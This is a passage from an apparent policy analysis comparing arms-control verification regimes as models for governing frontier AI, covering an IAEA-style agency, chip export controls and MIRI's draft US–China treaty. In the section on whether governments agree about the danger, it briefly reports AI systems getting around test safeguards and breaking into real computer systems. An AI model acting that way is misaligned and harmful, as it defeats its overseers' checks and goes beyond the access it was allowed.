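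Both sides then had to rely on their own intelligence. The State Department had high confidence that Russia had not exceeded the treaty's limits on a large scale in 2024, but thought it might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number at times. Russia's last declaration, in September 2022, had listed 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. Without inspections or new declarations, American officials could not tell whether Russia had since added a few.

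New START could be extended only once, for up to five years, and the United States and Russia used that extension in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the central limits for another year, but without verification, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes. President Trump said the offer sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally answered it. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

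Trump said he wanted a better treaty, and his officials also wanted to discuss China's arsenal. China refused to join disarmament talks at that stage and said the United States and Russia should make cuts first. Russia announced that it would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did, according to Liang (2026) in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. Six months after New START expired, a source told Kommersant that Moscow and Washington were not discussing the matter. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that the three countries' leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks, but announced no concrete agreement.

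Under New START, two rivals checked each other closely for nine years without an agency. The system depended on both of them, and when one government refused to take part, the inspections and the commission both stopped. A state can also shut out international inspectors, as North Korea did when it expelled the IAEA's in 2002. But the IAEA afterwards studied North Korea's nuclear sites by satellite and reported to its Board. When the Russian–American inspections stopped, there was no neutral body to tell other countries what was happening.

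### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans an entire class of weapons for its 193 parties, including the United States, Russia and China. It gives no state the special status that the five nuclear-weapon states have under the NPT. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague with about 500 staff, checks compliance. Of existing bodies, the OPCW is the closest to an AI agency that would be set up by its own treaty and would inspect the leading powers on the same terms as everyone else.

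Its inspectors began by watching states destroy the weapons they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. They stayed at the destruction plants while these were working, and the United States, the last country to finish, completed the job in July 2023. Inspecting the chemical industry has no such end point, because many ingredients of chemical weapons also have ordinary uses. The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules:

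- **Schedule 1** covers agents such as sarin, which have almost no peaceful use. A state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, for purposes such as research and testing protective equipment.
- **Schedule 2** covers chemicals with some commercial use. One is thiodiglycol, which goes into inks and can also be made into mustard gas.
- **Schedule 3** covers chemicals that industry uses in large quantities, such as phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War and now a raw material for plastics.

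States must also declare many plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, because some could be converted to make weapons. About 5,000 industrial plants are open to **routine inspection**, and before the pandemic the OPCW visited around 240 a year. At that rate the average plant would be inspected about once every twenty years, although plants that handle riskier chemicals are inspected more often. Inspectors compare the plant and its records with the state's declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals.

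The rules are lighter for less dangerous plants. A Schedule 2 plant gets 48 hours' notice of an inspection that may last four days, while Schedule 3 plants and those making unlisted chemicals get five days' notice and a one-day visit. For these last two groups together, the convention also limits the number of inspections in each country:

**Yearly maximum = 3 + 5% of declared plants, or 20, whichever is lower**

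A country with 100 such plants can receive eight inspections a year, but a country with 1,000 can receive only 20. The countries with the largest chemical industries therefore have the smallest share of their plants inspected. If an AI treaty copied this formula for data centres, most of the uninspected data centres would be in the countries with the most computing power.

Chemical companies worry about trade secrets and governments about military ones, so the convention provides for **managed access**. During the most intrusive inspections, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit sample analysis to whether a listed chemical is present, or let inspectors see only a few rooms, which they choose at random. A host that withholds something must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in another way. Data centre inspections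 would need similar rules, but logging off the computers could hide a violation that was running on them.

Routine inspections reach only declared plants. To look for undeclared ones, any party can demand a **challenge inspection** at any place in another party's territory, and the host has no right to refuse. The procedure runs to a timetable:

1. The requesting state names the site and the suspected violation.
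2. The OPCW's Executive Council, made up of 41 member states, has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which takes a three-quarters majority.
3. The host receives at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country.
4. Within 36 hours of the team's arrival, the host must bring it to the edge of the site, where it can monitor vehicles leaving.
5. Within 108 hours of arrival, the host must let the team inside under managed access. The inspection can last up to 84 hours.

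The right to request a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention is much stronger than the IAEA's right to a special inspection, which normally requires the state's agreement. But no state is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect.

Governments have several reasons not to request an inspection. A request may expose the intelligence behind it, and the suspect may respond with a request of its own. Five days can pass between notice and entry, which may be enough time to clear a small laboratory, and an inspection that finds nothing would make the suspect look innocent. Even open accusations have not led to a request. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops, but as of that November the OPCW had not opened an official investigation, according to *Do We Want an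 “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024). In Syria, the OPCW used specially created missions rather than inspections of this kind.

Defenders of challenge inspections say that the possibility of one deters cheating. Nobody can disprove this, because there is no record of the cheating that was deterred. But the threat must weaken as governments see, year after year, that none of them uses it. An AI agency could avoid some of this reluctance if its own staff could start such inspections, because no government would have to make the accusation.

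### The nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It takes effect only when 44 named states with nuclear technology have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified the treaty, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.

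The signatories created a Preparatory Commission in Vienna to get the verification system ready. Thirty years later the commission is still officially preparing, but most of the system already works. The plan provides for 337 facilities around the world, and about nine-tenths of them are finished:

| Method | Facilities | What they detect |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 stations | Shock waves in the ground |
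| Hydroacoustic | 11 stations | Sound waves in the oceans |
| Infrasound | 60 stations | Very low-frequency sound in the air |
| Radionuclide | 80 stations and 16 laboratories | Radioactive particles and gases |

Shock waves show where an explosion took place and roughly how large it was, but chemical explosives also shake the ground, so proof that an explosion was nuclear usually depends on radioactive traces. North Korea's first test, in October 2006, had a yield below one kiloton, less than a tenth of the Hiroshima bomb's. Seismic stations recorded it at once, and about two weeks later a station in northern Canada detected radioactive xenon consistent with a release from the test site. The network has detected all six of North Korea's tests.

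A data centre in Vienna sends the recordings to the signatories with a list of the events it has identified. Each government, not the centre's staff, decides whether an event was a nuclear test. A small country with no seismic network of its own can look at the same data as the United States.

On-site inspections cannot begin until the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is in force. A state could then request a search of up to 1,000 square kilometres, and at least 30 of the 51 members of an executive council would have to approve it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a requested inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it. The lack of inspections matters most for very small tests. In 2019 American intelligence officials said that Russia had probably carried out some, which Russia denied. The treaty's monitoring network was designed to detect explosions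 of about one kiloton anywhere in the world, and although it often detects smaller ones, it could not settle that dispute.

The commission is an encouraging precedent for building AI verification before states agree on a limit. Governments have paid for its monitoring network for three decades without being bound by the treaty it serves. But the network relies on detecting signals that nuclear explosions send across borders, and a training run sends no such signals. Satellites can detect a large data centre but cannot show what its chips are computing.

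### ABACC

During the 1970s and 1980s, Brazil and Argentina both ran secret uranium enrichment programmes. Neither had joined the NPT, and each feared that the other might build a bomb. After both countries returned to civilian government, their presidents began inviting each other to visit sensitive nuclear plants. In 1991 the two countries created the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), with headquarters in Rio de Janeiro.

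The Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) has a small permanent staff and calls on about 100 inspectors, who mostly work for the two countries' nuclear organisations and join ABACC for particular missions. Each country's inspectors check the other's plants. Under a separate agreement among Brazil, Argentina, ABACC and the IAEA, both agencies check the same material. They often inspect together and share equipment, but each must reach its own conclusion.

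This arrangement combines the two main options for AI. Inspectors from the other country have a strong reason to inspect thoroughly, and they learn how their neighbour's programme works. The IAEA's presence reassures everyone else, who might otherwise suspect two friendly governments of overlooking each other's secrets.

The agencies have also had to deal with industrial secrecy. In 2004 Brazil hid the centrifuges at its new Resende enrichment plant behind panels and refused to let IAEA inspectors see them. Brazil and the IAEA agreed that inspectors could instead see the surrounding pipes and valves and measure the uranium going in and out. Neither Brazil nor Argentina has accepted the Additional Protocol, so the IAEA has weaker rights to search for undeclared work there than in most countries with large nuclear industries.

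ABACC is weaker evidence for what the United States and China could do. Brazil and Argentina had modest nuclear programmes and no nuclear weapons, and they had already decided to end their rivalry when they created ABACC. Its inspections then helped to keep the peace between them.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union opposed inspections, and Western governments accepted this, partly because they doubted that such weapons had much military value. A party that suspects another of a breach can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of military biological work in Ukraine and asked the Council to investigate, but only China voted with Russia.

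The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that officially made vaccines and other civilian products. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found the story plausible. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had been responsible.

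American intelligence had suspected the Sverdlovsk plant for years, but Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only when one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Satellites had been little help because a tank for growing anthrax looks much like a tank for making vaccines. The proposed ban on some AI research would be hard to check for a similar reason, since forbidden and permitted work can use the same people and equipment.

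From 1995 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to laboratories, investigations of suspected violations and a new organisation to run them. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. Its negotiators argued that inspectors would be unlikely to catch a determined cheater and that visits would endanger the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. Supporters replied that the protocol would be useful even if it missed some cheaters, because occasional visits would force a violator to hide more and take greater risks. The Soviet biological weapons programme gives each side some support. Inspectors might have missed a weapons line inside a vaccine factory, but they would have had many questions about an organisation of that size.

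Talks on a verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed, and the parties have never agreed on one since. They are supposed to exchange annual declarations, but many never submit them, and nobody verifies the ones that are submitted. In 2022 the parties set up a working group to consider verification again. The convention has four permanent support staff, based in Geneva.

### The treaties compared

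Under all six arrangements, states keep the final say on whether someone has broken the rules, even where international staff collect the evidence.

| Treaty or body | Limited item | Inspector | Judge of violations | Staff or cost | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | Ground-launched missiles, 500–5,500 km | The other side's officers, until 2001 | Each government; joint commission for disputes | No staff of its own; up to 30 resident inspectors per side | Ended in 2019 |
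| New START | Long-range missiles, bombers and their warheads | The other side's officers | Each government; joint commission for disputes | No staff of its own; 18 inspections a year per side | Expired in February 2026 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | All chemical weapons; relevant industrial chemicals | OPCW staff | Member states, through the Executive Council and annual conference | About 500 staff; more than €80 million a year | In force |
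| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Nuclear explosions | Monitoring network; on-site inspectors only once in force | Each government, using shared data | About 300 staff; roughly $130 million a year | Not in force; network operating |
| ABACC | Nuclear material in Brazil and Argentina | The other country's inspectors, alongside the IAEA | The two governments; the IAEA's Board separately | Small secretariat; about 100 part-time inspectors | Operating |
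| Biological Weapons Convention | Biological weapons | None | Each government; complaints to the Security Council | Four support staff | In force without verification |

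## The case for a new agency

Supporters of an AI agency want a neutral body, which New START lacked when its inspections stopped. The agency's permanent international staff would apply the same rules to every developer and report to all member states, most of which have no frontier laboratory.

### What supporters expect of an agency

A government that accuses a rival of a secret training run has a reason to exaggerate, because slowing the rival helps its own companies and armed forces. Third countries would struggle to judge the accusation. International inspectors can also be wrong, but they have less to gain from a particular finding. In March 2003 the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, and that documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic.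 The United States and Britain, which had claimed otherwise, invaded anyway, and the American teams who then searched the country found no such programme. The IAEA could not prevent the war, but it gave other governments a sounder basis for their decisions than American intelligence did.

An agency also keeps its staff and methods when a treaty lapses or changes. When Iraq exposed gaps in nuclear safeguards, the IAEA already had the inspectors and laboratories it needed to start closing them. Nothing similar exists for AI. Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, complained in July 2026 that no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine an AI laboratory's work. The United States and China could each keep permanent inspectors of their own, so this argument matters most to other countries. It also assumes that an agency could recruit experts from some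 of the world's best-paying companies and keep them.

Both governments and companies have reasons to want a single standard. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, one of the most detailed designs for an agency, points out that governments want assurance that others are not undercutting their rules. Developers don't want to give a dozen regulators the same information in a dozen forms. For now, the companies largely write their own rules. Nine of the twelve leading companies have set thresholds at which a model calls for extra caution, but they have no common benchmark, according to *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times.

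According to the same article, the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. Other countries share the rest and have little influence over decisions that affect them. Accascina gives an example from the summer of 2026, when the US government used export controls to take Anthropic's most capable model offline for all users, then restored access two weeks later for roughly a hundred American institutions. No other country had a say. A treaty between Washington and Beijing would leave most countries in much the same position, while an agency would at least give them votes. It is unclear how much influence those votes would bring, since the leading nuclear states always have seats on the IAEA's Board.

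### From a company's blog post to a call by 20 governments

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and two co-founders wrote in a company post, "Governance of superintelligence", that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for the most advanced AI projects. Above some threshold of capability or computing power, an international authority would inspect systems, require audits and restrict how companies used their models. The next month the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said he would favour an agency modelled on the IAEA, though only member states could create it. Academics, several governments and the Pope took up similar ideas. Belfield, who supports the idea, admits that nobody had worked out a substantive proposal at the time, and critics quickly attacked the idea.

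In September 2024, the UN's advisory body on AI recommended an international scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments, but no agency for the time being. The dialogue held its first session in Geneva in July 2026, and the panel presented its preliminary report there. That same week, two people who had worked with the advisory body argued that the panel and the dialogue were no longer enough.

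Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, call for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. Simon Chesterman is a law professor at the National University of Singapore, and Wendy Hall is a computer scientist at the University of Southampton. They were partly answering Altman, who had just proposed a US-led forum without mentioning the UN. Their agency would maintain a shared base of evidence, support common standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and help governments build up their own regulators. It would not license every model, and they do not mention inspections. A coalition of willing states would start the agency. Chesterman and Hall regard the United States and China as indispensable in the long run, but would not let them delay its start.

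Accascina wants the UN to be present where companies build AI. He argues that its work so far concerns the "demand side", meaning how countries receive and use the technology. Two national institutes, one British and one American, test frontier models before release under voluntary agreements, and he asks why the other 191 UN members should not have the same assurance. As a first step, he proposes a small evaluation unit within the UN, to which companies would extend their existing agreements with the two institutes. He thinks companies might accept because the tests would give them a credential that foreign customers and governments trust.

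He expects the objection that neither the United States nor China wants to open its laboratories, and replies that an agreement between Washington and Moscow looked just as unlikely in 1953, four years before the IAEA began work. The IAEA is a good precedent for rivals founding an agency together but a poor one for opening their most sensitive sites, because it never inspected the plants where the two powers made their bombs.

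In September the idea gained the support of Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, for eight years. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) wrote in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that the world had governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI.

Four days later, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Leaders and ministers from 20 countries signed it, as did the president of the European Commission. The signatories ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems reach certain levels of capability. Guterres welcomed the initiative, but neither the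 United States nor China signed, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb told Politico that he also prefers something like the IAEA within the UN, but wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects the idea merely because of the UN's name. DCNews' Romanian report *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, which relays his remarks, adds that the signatories do not ask anyone to stop or slow research.

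Most of these proposals would therefore not create a body to check a limit. Chesterman and Hall want shared standards and evidence, Accascina wants tests, and the 20 governments have agreed only to explore an institution. The Korea Times article goes further and proposes voluntary pledges that lead to binding rules and an international enforcement body, but it does not say how that body would work. An agency set up for standards or testing could later take on inspections, as the IAEA did, but supporting such an agency does not yet mean supporting a verified limit.

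### Certifying regulators or inspecting data centres

People use the term "international AI agency" for different designs. Of the more detailed plans, one would divide the work between an international body and national regulators, and another would send international inspectors into data centres.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes an International AI Organisation that would certify jurisdictions. Its staff would examine whether a country's laws and regulator met the international standard, and leave the regulator to deal with the companies. Certified countries would refuse to import goods that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also deny those countries specialised chips.

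Their models are the UN's agencies for aviation and shipping and the Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering. The aviation agency's auditors examine a country's aviation authority rather than its airlines. If the authority does badly, other governments can restrict flights by that country's airlines, so the airlines have a reason to want a competent regulator.

A certifying body needs relatively few staff and lets companies keep their secrets within their own country, so governments may find it easier to accept. It works well when the danger comes from careless companies and the government honestly wants to control them. A limit between rival powers must also guard against cheating by a government, and the regulator works for that government. The IAEA guards against this by sending its own inspectors to check each state's accounts. Trager and colleagues also limit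 their plan to civilian AI, so it would not cover a military training run.

Belfield prefers an agency that monitors individual companies and computing clusters and may eventually inspect them itself. He says the difference between the two models is a matter of degree. His design borrows from both, because a country's overall standing with the agency would decide whether it could buy advanced chips.

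### Belfield's International AI Agency

National regulation comes first in Belfield's plan. A developer would notify its government before a very large training run, show that the run was acceptably safe, protect the model against theft, and let outsiders test it before release. The agency would bring these national systems into line with one another, monitor whether countries and companies kept to the common standards, and share the benefits of AI more widely. He sets out five phases:

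1. **Joint evidence.** National AI safety institutes test the newest models for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.
2. **A working network.** The institutes exchange data and staff and agree how to run particular tests. Once they all apply the same method at home, it is in effect an international standard.
3. **Common safeguards.** Governments use international AI summits to agree on levels of risk and what a developer must do at each. A permanent secretariat keeps the work going between summits.
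4. **Monitoring from a distance.** The agency compares what companies publish with the rules and with independent findings. It also tries out cryptographic methods that can confirm how chips are working without revealing what they compute.
5. **Audits on site.** Inspectors visit the largest data centres and examine randomly chosen chips or racks, mainly to make sure that nobody has tampered with the remote monitoring.

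Parts of the first two phases have happened. The British and American institutes test models before release, and Chesterman and Hall report that the network of institutes, now renamed, is developing shared methods. But no international body does the monitoring or audits of the later phases, and the tools for them need work. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, say that verification methods vary in maturity and that practical arrangements will require more research and testing. The American reporting threshold that Belfield relied on has also lapsed.

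Belfield calls on-site inspection a long-term goal and notes that the IAEA was more than a decade old before it had its standard inspection agreement. He also expects the work to be manageable, because only five to ten companies could afford frontier training runs. He estimates that the largest run in 2030 could use 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people, if costs and computing power keep rising as they did before 2024. A site like that would be hard to hide, and ten companies would be far fewer than the 1,400 locations that the IAEA covers.

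That advantage depends on where states set the limit. Belfield's plans concern training runs of around 10^26 FLOP and above. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's far stricter limits on training and chip clusters, inspectors would have many more places to check. Belfield says his plans would be much less compelling if developers found ways to train frontier models with less computing power or across many scattered sites.

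The likely membership is a more serious problem for a verified limit. Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of the United States and its allies, without China. He cites hostility between the two countries, Chinese anger at American chip controls, and Western fear of espionage. Such an agency could raise standards among its members, but it could not assure the United States that China was keeping to a limit, which is the main reason for wanting one verified.

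### The Secure Chips Agreement

An agency needs to give states a reason to join. Belfield proposes a second treaty for this, the Secure Chips Agreement, which he compares to the NPT. Article III of the NPT forbids parties to export nuclear material or the equipment for processing it to states without nuclear weapons unless safeguards apply to the material. Members of the Secure Chips Agreement would likewise not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. A state that refused inspection would lose its supply but could regain it by complying.

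The threat is credible because so few suppliers make these chips. Belfield reports that many steps in making an AI chip depend on one to three companies, while each sensitive item on the nuclear exporters' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. The crucial companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Stockpiling would not help an outsider for long, because each generation of chips soon becomes outdated. The restriction would not affect ordinary electronics, since only about one chip in 400,000 belongs to the most advanced AI class.

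States would have to know where chips were before they could withhold them. Belfield would start by giving each advanced chip a unique identity and recording every sale in a registry, which could begin with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Next, a chain of custody would make the last recorded holder responsible for any missing chip, and auditors would check suppliers at random. Later chips could contain features that confirm their location, limit how many can work together, or stop them from working unless a supplier keeps renewing permission. The agreement would cut off states that stayed outside the agency only in the last phase.

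Chip supply would be a strong incentive to join for a country such as Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, which imports its advanced chips and wants many more. The United States is itself a supplier, and its companies design the leading chips. Nobody could easily use supply to bring it into an agency or keep it there, so it would have to join because it wanted the limit.

The incentive could lead China either to join the agreement or to build up its own chip industry. The American export controls of 2022 already aimed to deny China the best chips, and Belfield argues that his agreement would at least offer a way to regain access. But every year of exclusion gives China more reason to develop its own industry, and as that industry improves, access to foreign chips becomes less valuable. In 2024 Belfield thought Chinese self-sufficiency was years if not decades away. The incentive is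 strongest before China becomes self-sufficient, but the plan's final phases may be many years off.

Taiwan adds a diplomatic difficulty, because it makes the most important chips and is not a member of the UN. The IAEA nevertheless inspects Taiwan's nuclear plants, under an arrangement that involves the United States. Belfield also accepts that many states would resent a club of chip producers, as many resent the NPT's two classes of state. He answers that export controls already exist and will probably stay, so the realistic choice is whether they come with a route to membership.

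### Whether governments agree about the danger

Critics of an "IAEA for AI" argue that the main powers agreed on the danger of nuclear weapons when they founded the IAEA, but do not agree on the danger of frontier AI. Belfield replies that the leading governments already accept that frontier AI could threaten national security. Where they still disagree, he expects joint testing to replace speculation with evidence. Critics also argue that software is too intangible to inspect and that the IAEA itself failed, but these are separate disputes about chips and enforcement.

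The nuclear comparison is a weaker objection to a new agency than critics suggest. In 1946 every government knew what had happened to Hiroshima, and the Baruch Plan still failed. The major powers later founded the IAEA without agreeing on how to limit weapons. An AI agency could begin with equally little agreement, but states would still have to agree on a limit before the agency could verify compliance.

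Testing may also fail to create the agreement Belfield hopes for, because tests before release are still a poor guide to how risky a model is in practice. Two governments could look at the same results and draw opposite conclusions.

Accidents may persuade governments sooner. The 20 governments that signed the September call pointed to AI systems that had got around test safeguards and broken into real computer systems. Washington and Beijing know of the same incidents, but both remain wary of measures that might slow their own development, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. In that report, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai propose human control over AI-enabled cyberattacks, a ban on AI attacks on nuclear command systems, and a military hotline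 for incidents. Neither government has publicly endorsed even these measures, which are meant to prevent accidental war and would not limit how powerful AI systems may become.

### Promoting AI and policing it

Belfield wants to copy the IAEA's "dual mandate" to promote a technology and guard against its misuse. This makes political sense because most countries will never host a frontier training run, and an agency that only inspected would ask them to help pay for checks on data centres in other countries. Access to useful AI systems, skills and computing power could give them a reason to take part, as access to civilian nuclear technology did under the NPT.

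But an organisation that promotes an industry may go easy on it. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and critics accused it of neglecting safety for the sake of growth. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave regulation to a separate body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

For almost seventy years, the IAEA has both promoted nuclear power and medical treatment and looked for material that could go into bombs. Combining these tasks has been easier because they concern different things. With frontier AI, some members may want to share the same system that others want to prevent. Belfield says his agency would promote frontier development and make it safe, not try to stop it. That aim suits a licensing scheme, in which developers may go ahead once they meet the standard, but it fits badly with a fixed cap, because members who expected better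 models from the agency would have a reason to press for a higher cap.

States could reduce the conflict by letting the agency promote only systems below the cap, such as existing models for medicine or farming. They could also follow the American example and give promotion and inspection to separate organisations. Inspectors at the IAEA compete with aid programmes for money, and separation would avoid this. However, the inspectorate would then have little to offer countries with nothing to inspect.

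## The case for a treaty between the leading AI states

Supporters of a treaty between the leading AI states would begin with the United States and China, whereas Belfield expected his agency to begin with the United States and its allies, probably without China. The two governments would agree on a limit, check each other's compliance, and bring in the rest of the world afterwards. The fullest version of this plan is the agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted in November 2025 and presented again, with few changes to its main text, at a conference in 2026.

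### Why begin with two governments

According to The Korea Times, the United States and China together have about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, so a limit that both kept would cover most of the places where anyone could train a frontier model. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody else did, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These are rough guesses, but on any similar numbers a limit without China would hardly be worth verifying.

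Two governments can also finish a negotiation that dozens might not. The nuclear test ban treaty is still not in force because nine states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it, while the INF Treaty and New START each needed the consent of only two states. Two governments would also find it easier to agree on a new cap when the technology changes.

An American president is unlikely to accept an international official's word that China has no secret training project, and Chinese leaders would be just as wary. Both countries already watch each other with satellites and intelligence services. A treaty can use these from its first day, while a new agency would still be hiring. Under the MIRI agreement, as under New START, each side promises not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide things from them.

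### Two governments and a technical body

An American–Chinese Executive Council heads the MIRI agreement described by Scher and colleagues. It sets policy, adopts the budget and approves surprise inspections, and can act only if all its members agree. Other states may gain seats later. Until then, the Council can invite selected governments to join its discussions and see sensitive information, but they have no vote.

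The Coalition Technical Body sits below the Council, which appoints its Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, and can dismiss them. The body starts with seven divisions, whose work includes tracking chips, checking how owners use them, classifying research and collecting intelligence from member states. Either government can veto its decisions.

The technical body coordinates the checking, but member states do much of it. Scher and colleagues say they centralised only the functions that must be central. The body must give the two powers' governments everything it receives or produces, unfiltered, to support their own verification, a right no other member has.

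### What members would have to do

The agreement's main cap on training is 10^24 FLOP, with a lower cap of 10^23 FLOP for further training of existing models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download the weights of many of them. Nobody can recall those copies, but states can still forbid the large training runs that would make them much more capable.

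For a new training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must submit its code, give officials supervised access to its data, and estimate the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then each approve the run in writing. The developer may use only methods on an approved list. These rules apply in every member country, so a Brazilian company that wanted to train a model with 10^23 FLOP would need permission from an American and a Chinese official, unless the technical body had exempted that kind of work, as it may for medicine or self-driving cars.

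Members have 120 days to find every cluster larger than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared facility. They must submit a register of the chips, with serial numbers where these exist, and update it every 90 days. Moving chips requires two weeks' notice and the technical body's approval. A broken chip counts as working until officials certify its destruction. Owners keep their chips and may use them for permitted work, and large data centres can stay where they are.

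The limit of 16 follows from the training caps. At a realistic but optimistic rate of use, the time a cluster needs to reach each threshold is:

| Cluster size (H100 equivalents) | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days |

Scher and colleagues think sites with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, but are unsure about sites with 1,000. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could exceed the main cap in under two weeks. Their timetable also allows two years to register clusters of 16 to 100 chips, although the text of the agreement gives members 120 days to register all of them.

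Once the chips are in declared facilities, inspectors continuously check how the chips are being used. At first, inspectors do this on site, helped by cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. If the checks do not give enough assurance, the chips must be switched off. Sensitive sites, such as military data centres, could give foreign inspectors less access. Scher and colleagues admit that this exception could damage the agreement if other members thought it unfair.

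The restrictions on research cover methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways of splitting a training run between scattered sites, and better AI chips. The technical body decides which of this research to ban and which to allow under supervision. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, remains unrestricted. Each country needs its own agency to punish violations. American and Chinese officials interview researchers and may place auditors in organisations that could be hiding forbidden work.

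### Either power can block an inspection

Any member can ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected site. The host must grant access within 24 hours, compared with up to five days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A country can receive up to 20 such inspections a year.

But the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, and the article on inspections makes no exception when a Council member is the suspect. As drafted, China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. The Council would presumably need the same consensus to find either of them in violation. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, no suspect can stop an inspection alone. The MIRI agreement would impose much tighter limits than the Convention, yet it gives inspectors a weaker right to enter undeclared sites in the two countries that matter most.

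Defenders of a treaty could answer that vetoing an inspection would be revealing. Each government would already have inspectors in the other's declared data centres, its own intelligence, and possibly an informant, since members must protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. If China refused access to a building that American intelligence had named, the United States would have reason to suspect a violation. Other countries would benefit less, because they would know only that one government had made an accusation and the other had rejected it.

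### Outsiders and leavers

Under the agreement, only members may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Members would normally refuse requests from non-members for AI chips or the machines that make them. Non-members could still rent monitored computing power in member countries, though Scher and colleagues note that members could withdraw this access too.

Members can normally buy chips from one another, but any sale of chip-making equipment needs the whole Council's consent. Chips become outdated within a few years, while a factory can keep producing new ones for much longer. Scher and colleagues worry that a country might join, build up a chip industry and then leave.

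The agreement has no end date. A member may withdraw with a year's notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, wording also found in other arms treaties. During that year it must give up or disable all its covered clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Scher and colleagues say that such conditions go beyond any they could readily find in earlier treaties.

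A small country might accept these terms because it could not resist the others. It is much harder to see who would make the United States dismantle its data centres after it had decided to leave. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards that states could add, such as installing switches that would let each power permanently shut down the other's clusters, or placing important data centres in third countries, but their draft does not require them. Without them, the withdrawal rules are weakest against the two members whose departure would do the most damage.

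### The earlier draft, with fifteen seats

MIRI's leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The annotated treaty on the book's website shares many sentences with the later November agreement. The agreement's commentary mentions the International Superintelligence Agency in one place, although that agency exists only in the website treaty. The two texts differ mainly in who holds power.

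| Question | Draft published with the book | MIRI agreement, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
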